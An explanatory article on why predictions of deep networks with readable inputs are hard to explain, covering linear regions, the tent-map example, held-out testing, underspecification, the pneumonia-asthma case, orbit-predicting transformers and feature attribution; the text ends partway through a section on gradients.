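# Limits of explaining predictions from deep models with interpretable inputs

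## What makes a prediction from readable inputs hard to explain

Many machine-learning models take *interpretable inputs*, which are variables a person can understand without knowing anything about the model. A lender's model may use an applicant's income, age and debts. A hospital's may use blood pressure and a few laboratory values, and a model of an orbit may use a planet's coordinates. Even the people who built such a model may be unable to explain why it made a particular prediction.

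Predictions from readable inputs can be hard to explain because of the steps between input and output. A *deep compositional model*, of which the neural network is the main example, computes its output by applying a series of nonlinear functions, each to the results of the last. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every number in it and repeat the whole calculation. But they usually lack a short account of the calculation that is also *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model computes and does not merely sound plausible. This lack is called *opacity*.

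Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), name finance, law and health as the areas where opacity worries people most. They also point out that in most black-box models only the inputs and outputs, not the quantities in between, have a meaning that people recognise.

### Models with a separate term for each input

In a linear model, each input adds or subtracts a separate amount, a breakdown that deep models generally lack. Suppose a credit score equals 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 25 scores 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. The whole calculation is a base of 40, plus 30 points for income, minus 20 for debt.

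An *additive model* is less restrictive. Its output is the sum of a separate function of each input, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, and each function can be any curve. For example, higher income might raise the output a lot up to 50 thousand and hardly at all after that. The reader can still plot each curve and read off how much that input adds to an applicant's output.

A network has the form f(x) = fₖ(…f₂(f₁(x))…), where each function is a layer made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Much of the theory concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinearity, the whole chain would simplify to a single linear function, as Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023)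 note in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*.

Income has no term of its own in this formula. The units of the first layer mix it with age and debt, and each later layer mixes the results again. The prediction is hard to explain both because of how the inputs combine and because of how many different formulas the network contains.

### Interactions

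Two inputs *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A single ReLU unit can produce an interaction. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant has missed payments and x₂ be 1 if the applicant has recently lost a job, where both are 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Setting x₁ to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so the missed payments seem to account for all of it. Removing the job loss has the same effect, so the two shares add up to 2. There are decent arguments for splitting the output equally, but the split is a convention for reporting on the unit, and no quantity inside the unit corresponds to it.

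A person can easily explain one interaction of this kind by saying "both together", but a model can have a great many. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, and any subset may have an effect that its members lack separately. An additive model of the same inputs has only 20 curves. Depth also makes interactions easy to build. Milkert and colleagues describe a standard construction in which a stack of small layers approximates x² with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, a network that can approximate squares can also approximate the product xy, which is a pure interaction.

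### Linear regions

The other difficulty is that each ReLU unit switches on or off depending on the input. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit changes state, the network computes one fixed linear formula. A *linear region* is a part of the input space where this holds.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, so the input space is a plane. Three units in the first layer cut the plane into seven regions along three straight lines. A single unit in the second layer adds a fourth line, which bends wherever it crosses one of the first three because the formula for the unit's input changes there. The fourth line passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, making 13 regions in total.

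With more layers the growth can become multiplicative. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this as folding. A layer can map several separate parts of its input space onto the same place, and whatever the later layers compute at that place then applies to all of those parts. A cut that a late layer makes once reappears in every folded copy. For d inputs and L layers of n units each, the maximum number of regions is at least

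⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)],

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the bound in a more general form, for layers of different widths. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, a very small network, it comes to 16⁴ × 529, or about 34.7 million regions.

Inside any one region, the network is as readable as a linear model, and software can extract its exact coefficients. Gaines and Bi proved that, however deep or wide the network is, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the average is therefore at most 20. An applicant could get a correct formula for their own case and the formulas for the neighbouring regions, but an overview of all the formulas is harder to provide.

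### A worked example: the tent map

The simplest case has one input between 0 and 1. The *tent map* is the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Computing it takes two units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it suits a deep network well because its output also lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input to another copy of the same module. Ten stacked copies form a network of ten layers with two units each.

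For the input 0.300, the first layer gives 2 × 0.300 − 4 × 0 = 0.600. The second gives 2 × 0.600 − 4 × 0.100 = 0.800, and the third gives 2 × 0.800 − 4 × 0.300 = 0.400. After that, the values alternate between 0.8 and 0.4. The input 0.301 gives almost the same values at first.

| Layer | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
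| 2 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.144 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.112 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.576 |

The gap doubles at each layer as long as both values are on the same side of the peak at 1/2. After layer 7 they are on opposite sides, so the next layer brings them partly back together, and then the doubling resumes. An input difference of one thousandth becomes an output difference of more than a half.

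Each layer also doubles the number of straight pieces, from 2 after the first to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after the tenth, each less than a thousandth wide. The network computes 308 − 1024x on the piece containing 0.300 and 1024x − 308 on the next piece, which contains 0.301. Both formulas are exact, so the correct answer to how the output responds to a slightly larger input is that it falls steeply at 0.300 and rises steeply at 0.301.

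A network with a single hidden layer could compute the same function, but it would need at least 1,023 units, compared with 20 in the deep network. This is because the function has 1,023 kinks and each unit in the single layer contributes at most one. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) explains the difference by analogy with polynomials. Adding two polynomials gives a degree no higher than the larger of their degrees, while composing them multiplies the degrees.

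### Many pieces, short explanation

The ten-layer tent network has a very short explanation, even though it looks opaque on this evidence. It folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length, ten times. Telgarsky also gives a closed form that skips the intermediate layers. For ten layers, this amounts to multiplying the input by 512, dropping the whole-number part, and applying the tent map once. An input of 0.300 gives 153.6, then 0.6, then 0.8. An input of 0.301 gives 154.112, then 0.112, then 0.224. A reader can check either prediction by hand, and the explanation is faithful for every input in the interval.

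So the number of linear regions is a poor measure of opacity. The account is short because all ten layers are alike. If each layer had its peak in a different place, as in the networks that Milkert and colleagues build, the function would still have 1,024 pieces, and a complete account would have to list ten peak positions but would still be quite short. If the layers were wide and their weights unrelated, there might be no description shorter than the weights themselves, or there might be one that nobody has found. Conversely, a linear model with 5,000 inputs has exactly one region, but no one can hold it in mind.

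### How many regions trained networks have

The tent network also relies on deliberately chosen, precise weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of a similar sawtooth network, and the number of pieces fell drastically. They also proved that in a network with random weights, which is how training normally starts, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units, far below the exponential maximum. In networks they trained to recognise handwritten digits, the count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying near one region per unit throughout.

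In their second paper of that year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) consider the whole input space. They derive that a network with N units, d inputs and random weights has, on average, at most roughly Nᵈ/d! regions, regardless of depth. They tested this by training a network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where more regions should help. The network had three layers of 32 units, for which the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose somewhat during training but stayed within a small multiple of that figure. The maximum for the same architecture is at least the 34.7 million computed above.

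Later work has added detail without contradicting the earlier findings. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on random labels and counted every region inside a fixed square. They found about 1,150 regions before training. After long training, the count was above 4,000 with 500 points to memorise, but only about 40 with 10,000. The network failed to form a usable boundary between the two labels with 10,000 points, so the low count does not indicate a simple solution.

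In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues used targets with a single input and a known number of straight pieces. Their theorem gives a lower bound of two units for a target with four pieces, but the smallest network that met their accuracy criterion had 108. None of their networks, which had up to 192 units, fitted a target with 24 pieces.

The number of linear regions also changes during training. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced an earlier observation that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply very late in training, at about the time the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to its input.

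Ordinary training stays so far from the maximum partly because the tent network needs steep slopes in every layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if each layer's output shrinks to less than half its height, stacking more layers adds no oscillation and flattens the function. The advantage of depth in this example disappears if we measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights, in a suitable sense, instead of by its number of units. A different training method can avoid this limit, though. Milkert and colleagues adjusted the positions of the peaks instead of the raw weights, which guarantees 2ᵈ regions for a network of depth d throughout that phase of training. On smooth, convex functions of one variable, their errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training.

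These results rule out the idea that networks are opaque because training fills them with exponentially many pieces, but the number of pieces can still be huge. It is small only relative to the maximum possible, and the number of inputs is an exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula for it. For a network with 96 units and an ordinary small table with ten inputs, the formula gives about 18 trillion pieces. A data set with a million rows can touch at most a million of them, but that is still too many linear formulas for a person to read. An explanation therefore depends on whether the formulas share a pattern that a person can find and state. Finding one is hard even in tiny trained networks, and complexity theorists have proved that some questions about a prediction are computationally harder to answer for networks than for linear models.

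### Three meanings of "why this prediction?"

People disagree about explanation partly because "Why did the model give this prediction?" can be three different questions. Someone who asks this may want to know the model's *mechanism*, meaning the steps of its computation, described at a level a person can follow. They may want to know which inputs the output depended on, and how. Or they may want to know what in the world makes the prediction right.

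The tent network computes its output at 0.300 by folding the input ten times. The output depends on the network's only input, with a slope of −1024 that holds for less than a thousandth in either direction. The question about the world has no answer because the network doesn't model anything in the world.

In a real application all three questions have answers, and the answers can differ greatly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The model's output did depend on asthma, but probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that thought asthma itself lowered the risk, and used the model to decide who needed urgent care, might have withheld the treatment that had kept the risk low.

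A model can be perfectly readable and still mislead readers about the world. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who sees the coefficient and repeats the arithmetic could therefore still be wrong about vaccines. Tull and colleagues also distinguish structure in the model from structure in the world, and warn in particular against confusing the causal relations inside a network with those in the phenomenon it predicts.

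### Opacity, transparency and post-hoc explanation

Philosophers called the problem with the mechanism epistemic opacity before deep learning became common. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not possibly know them. Opacity therefore depends on the person and can change over time, so a model that is opaque to a loan officer may be clear to an engineer, or to the same loan officer a year later.

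The definition's weak point is the word "relevant". Durán and Formanek (2018) interpret it in terms of whether a person can survey the steps in a finite time. On that reading, the 20-unit tent network is transparent and a network with a billion weights is not. But a person can survey every step and still lack a short account of them. They could work through all ten layers for the input 0.300, get every number in the table right, and never notice the folding.

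Lipton distinguishes three senses of the opposite term, transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, which requires interpretable inputs. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

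Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but one with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify which kind of interpretability they mean. He adds that people are not transparent in any of these three ways.

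People instead offer *post-hoc explanations*, Lipton's other category, which come from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Such an explanation may be a text, a picture, a list of similar past cases, or a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the model and its accuracy unchanged. They can also be useful without showing how the model works, as when a diagnostic system displays earlier patients who resemble the current one.

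Lipton worries about what makes such an explanation correct, because much of the work he surveyed had no standard for this, and some of it only asked people which explanations they liked. A method tuned to please its users may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading, even if no one intends it to.

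## What testing on unseen data shows and does not show

A prediction is easier to check than an explanation, because anyone can compare it with what happened. Before releasing a model, developers usually set aside some of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the cases they set aside. This *held-out test* is the usual evidence that a model works. It is good evidence only of how often the model is right, and only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

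### What the test guarantees

Suppose a lender tests a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The model's *true error*, p, is the proportion of mistakes it would make on the whole population of applicants. The lender cannot observe p, but can measure the error on n test cases that come independently from that population. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error is likely to be from p. For any margin t,

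P(|measured error − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²),

where exp(x) means e to the power x.

To derive it, let Z be 1 for a test case the model gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, so that Z − p is zero on average. The measured error exceeds p by at least t when the sum S of the n values of Z − p is at least nt. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(sS) is at least exp(snt). The probability that a positive quantity with average A is at least L is at most A/L. The probability that the measured error exceeds p by at least t is therefore at most the average of exp(sS) divided by exp(snt).

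Because the cases are independent, the average of exp(sS) is the product of n equal factors, each the average of exp(s(Z − p)). Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), because its logarithm has value and slope zero at s = 0, and the logarithm's second derivative is the variance of a variable that is either 0 or 1, which cannot exceed 1/4. The probability is therefore at most exp(n(s²/8 − st)). This bound is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers a measured error that is too low, which gives the factor of 2.

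With 10,000 test cases, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The lender can then be 95% confident that the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, so a measured error of 8% would put the true error between 6.6% and 9.4%. With 100 test cases, the margin would be 13.6 points.

The derivation uses only whether each prediction was right. The numbers of inputs, layers and weights do not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is as strong for a huge network as for an additive model. For the same reason, it does not show how the model reaches its predictions. In the tent map example from the previous section, the ten-layer network, a network with one very wide layer, and the shortcut that starts by multiplying the input by 512 all give the same output for every input, so they would get identical scores on any test even though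 they take different steps.

The guarantee holds only if the lender fixes the model before seeing the test results. Otherwise, the model could be a table of the correct answers for the test cases, which would score perfectly but be useless for anyone outside the test data. Choosing among models by their test scores weakens the guarantee less. If the lender fixes 1,000 models in advance and picks the one with the best test score, the 95% margin widens from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

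Testing on unseen data also measures only average error, so a model with an error of 2% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants.

### When future cases differ

The hardest condition to meet is that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. The same kinds of applicant must appear in the same proportions, and their incomes and debts must relate to repayment in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract that covers a model's overall performance on future data from the training distribution. If a recession changes who can repay, the contract no longer applies, even if the test was large.

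Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking* that such changes, called *dataset shift*, can worsen a model's performance over time, and that experts often recommend regular updates. But an update produces a new function that the old test result does not cover, so the lender has to test again.

### Different models with the same score

In the 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that most statisticians assumed a form for the process that had produced their data and then estimated its parameters. A smaller group treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the smaller group but noted that test scores may not identify a single best model, because many different models often have almost the same error. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in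 which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 candidate inputs for a linear model. If many of the resulting models predict about equally well, a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which inputs matter.

Models with equal scores can also make different decisions. Two yes-or-no models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of all cases. If a lender used one of them to decide on loans, the decision for up to one applicant in five would depend on which model the lender chose.

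D'Amour and colleagues studied how such models behave under new conditions. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with similar held-out error. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two readable parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. By the usual formula, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

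D'Amour and colleagues produced pairs of forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast they got depended on where they started the fitting procedure. The equations were known and both parameters had plain meanings, so opacity did not cause the difference.

The second example from D'Amour and colleagues is also a readable model. It is a genetic risk score, a linear model that adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants are so closely correlated that developers keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. On participants the researchers classed as non-British, the errors varied far more from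 score to score, and a score's rank in one group only weakly predicted its rank in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

The most relevant experiment on deep networks is by D'Amour and colleagues, who trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained three types of network with five random seeds each; a seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All 15 networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the held-out test, by a standard measure of accuracy for rare events.

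The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records. In a second version, they also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Timing and the choice of tests largely reflect hospital routine, although kidney function varies somewhat over the day. The networks' scores fell and became more spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a network with no time input matched the original held-out score. The networks therefore did not need the time of day to reach that score, and chance helped determine how much each one relied on it.

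D'Amour and colleagues also give a theoretical result for wide networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. Two such networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on the original distribution, yet their prediction functions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while barely affecting the other's.

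These experiments probably understate the problem, because the researchers changed little except the seed for the deep networks. However, the experiments provide direct evidence only about what the outputs depend on, not about the steps inside the networks. Researchers have since found small networks that use different internal algorithms to solve the same task.

### A pattern that the test data share

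Some of the high-scoring models in the kidney example may rely on the right patterns, but in other cases a model scores higher on the test by relying on a wrong one. The best-known example is the pneumonia model from the previous section, which predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happened.

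In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a type of linear model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

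In the records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal that a model had wrongly learned to treat asthma as protective, since those patients had received the same kind of care. A model that treated asthma as dangerous would have tended to score worse. One of the project's data sets had 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on 4,352 independent cases has a margin of about 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. A larger test set would have narrowed this margin, but it would also have given stronger support to the misleading asthma pattern.

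To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know a patient's risk of death if sent home. The test also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records. This would no longer have been true if hospitals had used the model to decide admissions and stopped admitting asthmatic patients.

The evidence that the neural networks learned the asthma rule is indirect. Caruana and colleagues infer it from the fact that the rule-based system learned the rule, but nobody found the rule inside a network. The inference is plausible, since asthma also had a negative weight in logistic regression, and the same pattern appeared in a much later, largely additive model.

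### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

It is easier to investigate what a network has learned when the correct laws are known, as they are for planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

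In one study, researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the x and y coordinates of the bodies every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in the sequence.

On held-out solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

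Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on its *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned this should generalise according to the state when it learns a new task.

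To test whether the transformer generalised by state, the researchers made 100 small data sets, each pairing 100 orbits with values of a quantity calculated from the state by a linear formula. They further trained (*fine-tuned*) a separate copy of the transformer on each data set and collected the copies' predictions for new inputs. If the copies generalised by state, inputs with similar states would get similar predictions. The researchers compared the results with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. The copies did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

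The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, it predicted only the strength of the force. The researchers took five random samples of these predictions and applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each sample.

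| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these makes physical sense, and three leave out the distance. When the researchers applied the same method to an oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the method itself can work.

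There is probably no short formula that fits the transformer's predictions well. The search found unrelated formulas for five similar samples, all drawn at random from one test set, with predictions from one fine-tuned model. This explanation is simpler than Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The oracle also had an advantage over the transformer, which could not work out the force on a light planet from the planet's path alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the path around a heavy sun hardly does. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths give more information about both masses. The search again found a wrong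 formula, m₁/exp(r).

The probe measures how a network behaves after fine-tuning, which changes its weights. The results are strong evidence that this transformer does not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. They do not show how the original network calculated the next position. It could have used the geometry of ellipses, many separate rules of thumb, or a partly Newtonian calculation that the fine-tuned network did not use. The probe can also test only a set of laws that the researcher proposes in advance.

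Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and the networks' top choices were nearly always legal. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They tended not to distinguish between two such boards, and predicting legal moves does not require that distinction.

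### Recovering Newton's forces with a different design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's design for the failure with orbits, starting with how it represents the 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training, so nothing marks two neighbouring bins as close together in space. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Newton's law requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from blurred positions. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store positions accurately in a nonlinear form, and the accuracy of its predictions suggests that it does something like this.

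They then trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this. With the best settings for each, the continuous version was more accurate than the binned version for every amount of training data they tried.

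Their last change was to the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network receives. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion follows the approximate rule

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Two positions are therefore enough for a network that can work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. Liu and colleagues looked for both mechanisms with *linear probes*, which are linear formulas that estimate a chosen quantity from the numbers inside a network. They report the R² for the layer where each probe worked best.

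| Past positions in the context | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The network with the short context represents Newton's forces almost exactly, while the one with the long context represents Kepler's ellipses almost exactly. The long-context network makes better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise. A developer choosing by held-out error would therefore have picked the network that does not represent the forces precisely.

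Liu and colleagues' reply answers a different question from the one Vafa and colleagues asked. They did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments, so their work does not show whether the short-context network would apply Newton's law to a new task. Their sun always has the same mass, so the force depends only on position. A probe can also find a quantity inside a network that the network does not use. And the researchers relied on knowing the answer when they reduced the context to two positions and when they decided what to probe for. Still, they make a good case that transformers need not fail as the original one did, and that small design choices can change what a network represents while it continues to predict well.

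### Is tested reliability enough?

Some people accept that testing does not reveal a model's mechanism but think this matters less than critics suppose. Their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

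If results matter more than explanations, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable could lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report that several authors have called this preference a possible "lethal prejudice", but they reject the charge themselves. People who put results first can also answer the pneumonia case. The model accurately predicted deaths under the usual care, so hospitals could use it to find patients for whom the usual care is not enough. They should not use it for a decision on which nobody has tested it.

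The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a general version of this position, called *computational reliabilism*. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing the output of a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to produce true outputs, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can include technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by other researchers, such as replication.

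Durán does not think test accuracy is enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, so the original result did not seem to come from memorisation. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for judging anyone a criminal by their facial features, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any serious account of it. He also argues that identifying the functions inside the network that produced the classification would not help, because justifying an output by the process that generated it is circular.

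Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

Computational reliabilism requires much more than a good held-out score, and its supporters disagree with advocates of explanation mainly about whether the rest of the evidence can come from outside the model. One difficulty is that reliability is a property of a class of cases, and every patient belongs to many classes. A model could be right about 95% of pneumonia patients but wrong about most of those who also have a rare condition. Developers can separately test only the groups they think of, and results for small groups have wide margins of error. Even a separate test on asthmatic patients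 would have missed the pneumonia problem, because those patients' recorded outcomes already included the effects of intensive care.

Smart, James and colleagues argue on moral grounds that, in some high-stakes settings, a reliable model may justify a belief without justifying the decision to deploy the model. They think that justifying deployment requires people to build robust human processes around the model's outputs.

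The pneumonia researchers rejected the neural networks for a more practical reason. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have recommended sending them home. A clinical trial might have revealed such a pattern, but only by putting patients at risk. The researchers went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

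## How the main explanation methods work

Since the pneumonia project, researchers have developed many methods for explaining trained models. Most use only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, or its gradients, so they work on almost any network.

These methods can show which inputs a prediction depends on, and how, but not the steps the network takes to compute it. Like a held-out test, they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps.

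### A network that compares two incomes

Suppose a lender compares the income an applicant states, x₁, with the income in an official record, x₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A network with two ReLU units computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one unit is on at a time, so f is the size of the gap between the stated and recorded incomes. The lender flags an application when f is at least 0.4. One applicant states an income of 0.8, but the record shows 0.3, so f is 0.5 and the lender flags the application. The reason for the flag is clear, which makes it easy to judge what each method reports.

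Several of the methods produce a *feature attribution*, a score for each input feature meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call an attribution additive if the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the actual input x and its output for a reference input x′, called the *baseline*. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Depending on the method, the user must choose the baseline, what it means for an input feature to be absent, a path from the baseline to the input, which other inputs count as nearby, or a rule for passing credit back through the layers.

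### Gradients and occlusion

The *gradient*, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output with respect to each input, so it describes how the output responds to very small changes. For this applicant the first unit is on and the second is off, so f = x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is (+1, −1). Raising the stated income by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.01, and raising the recorded income by 0.01 would lower it by the same amount.

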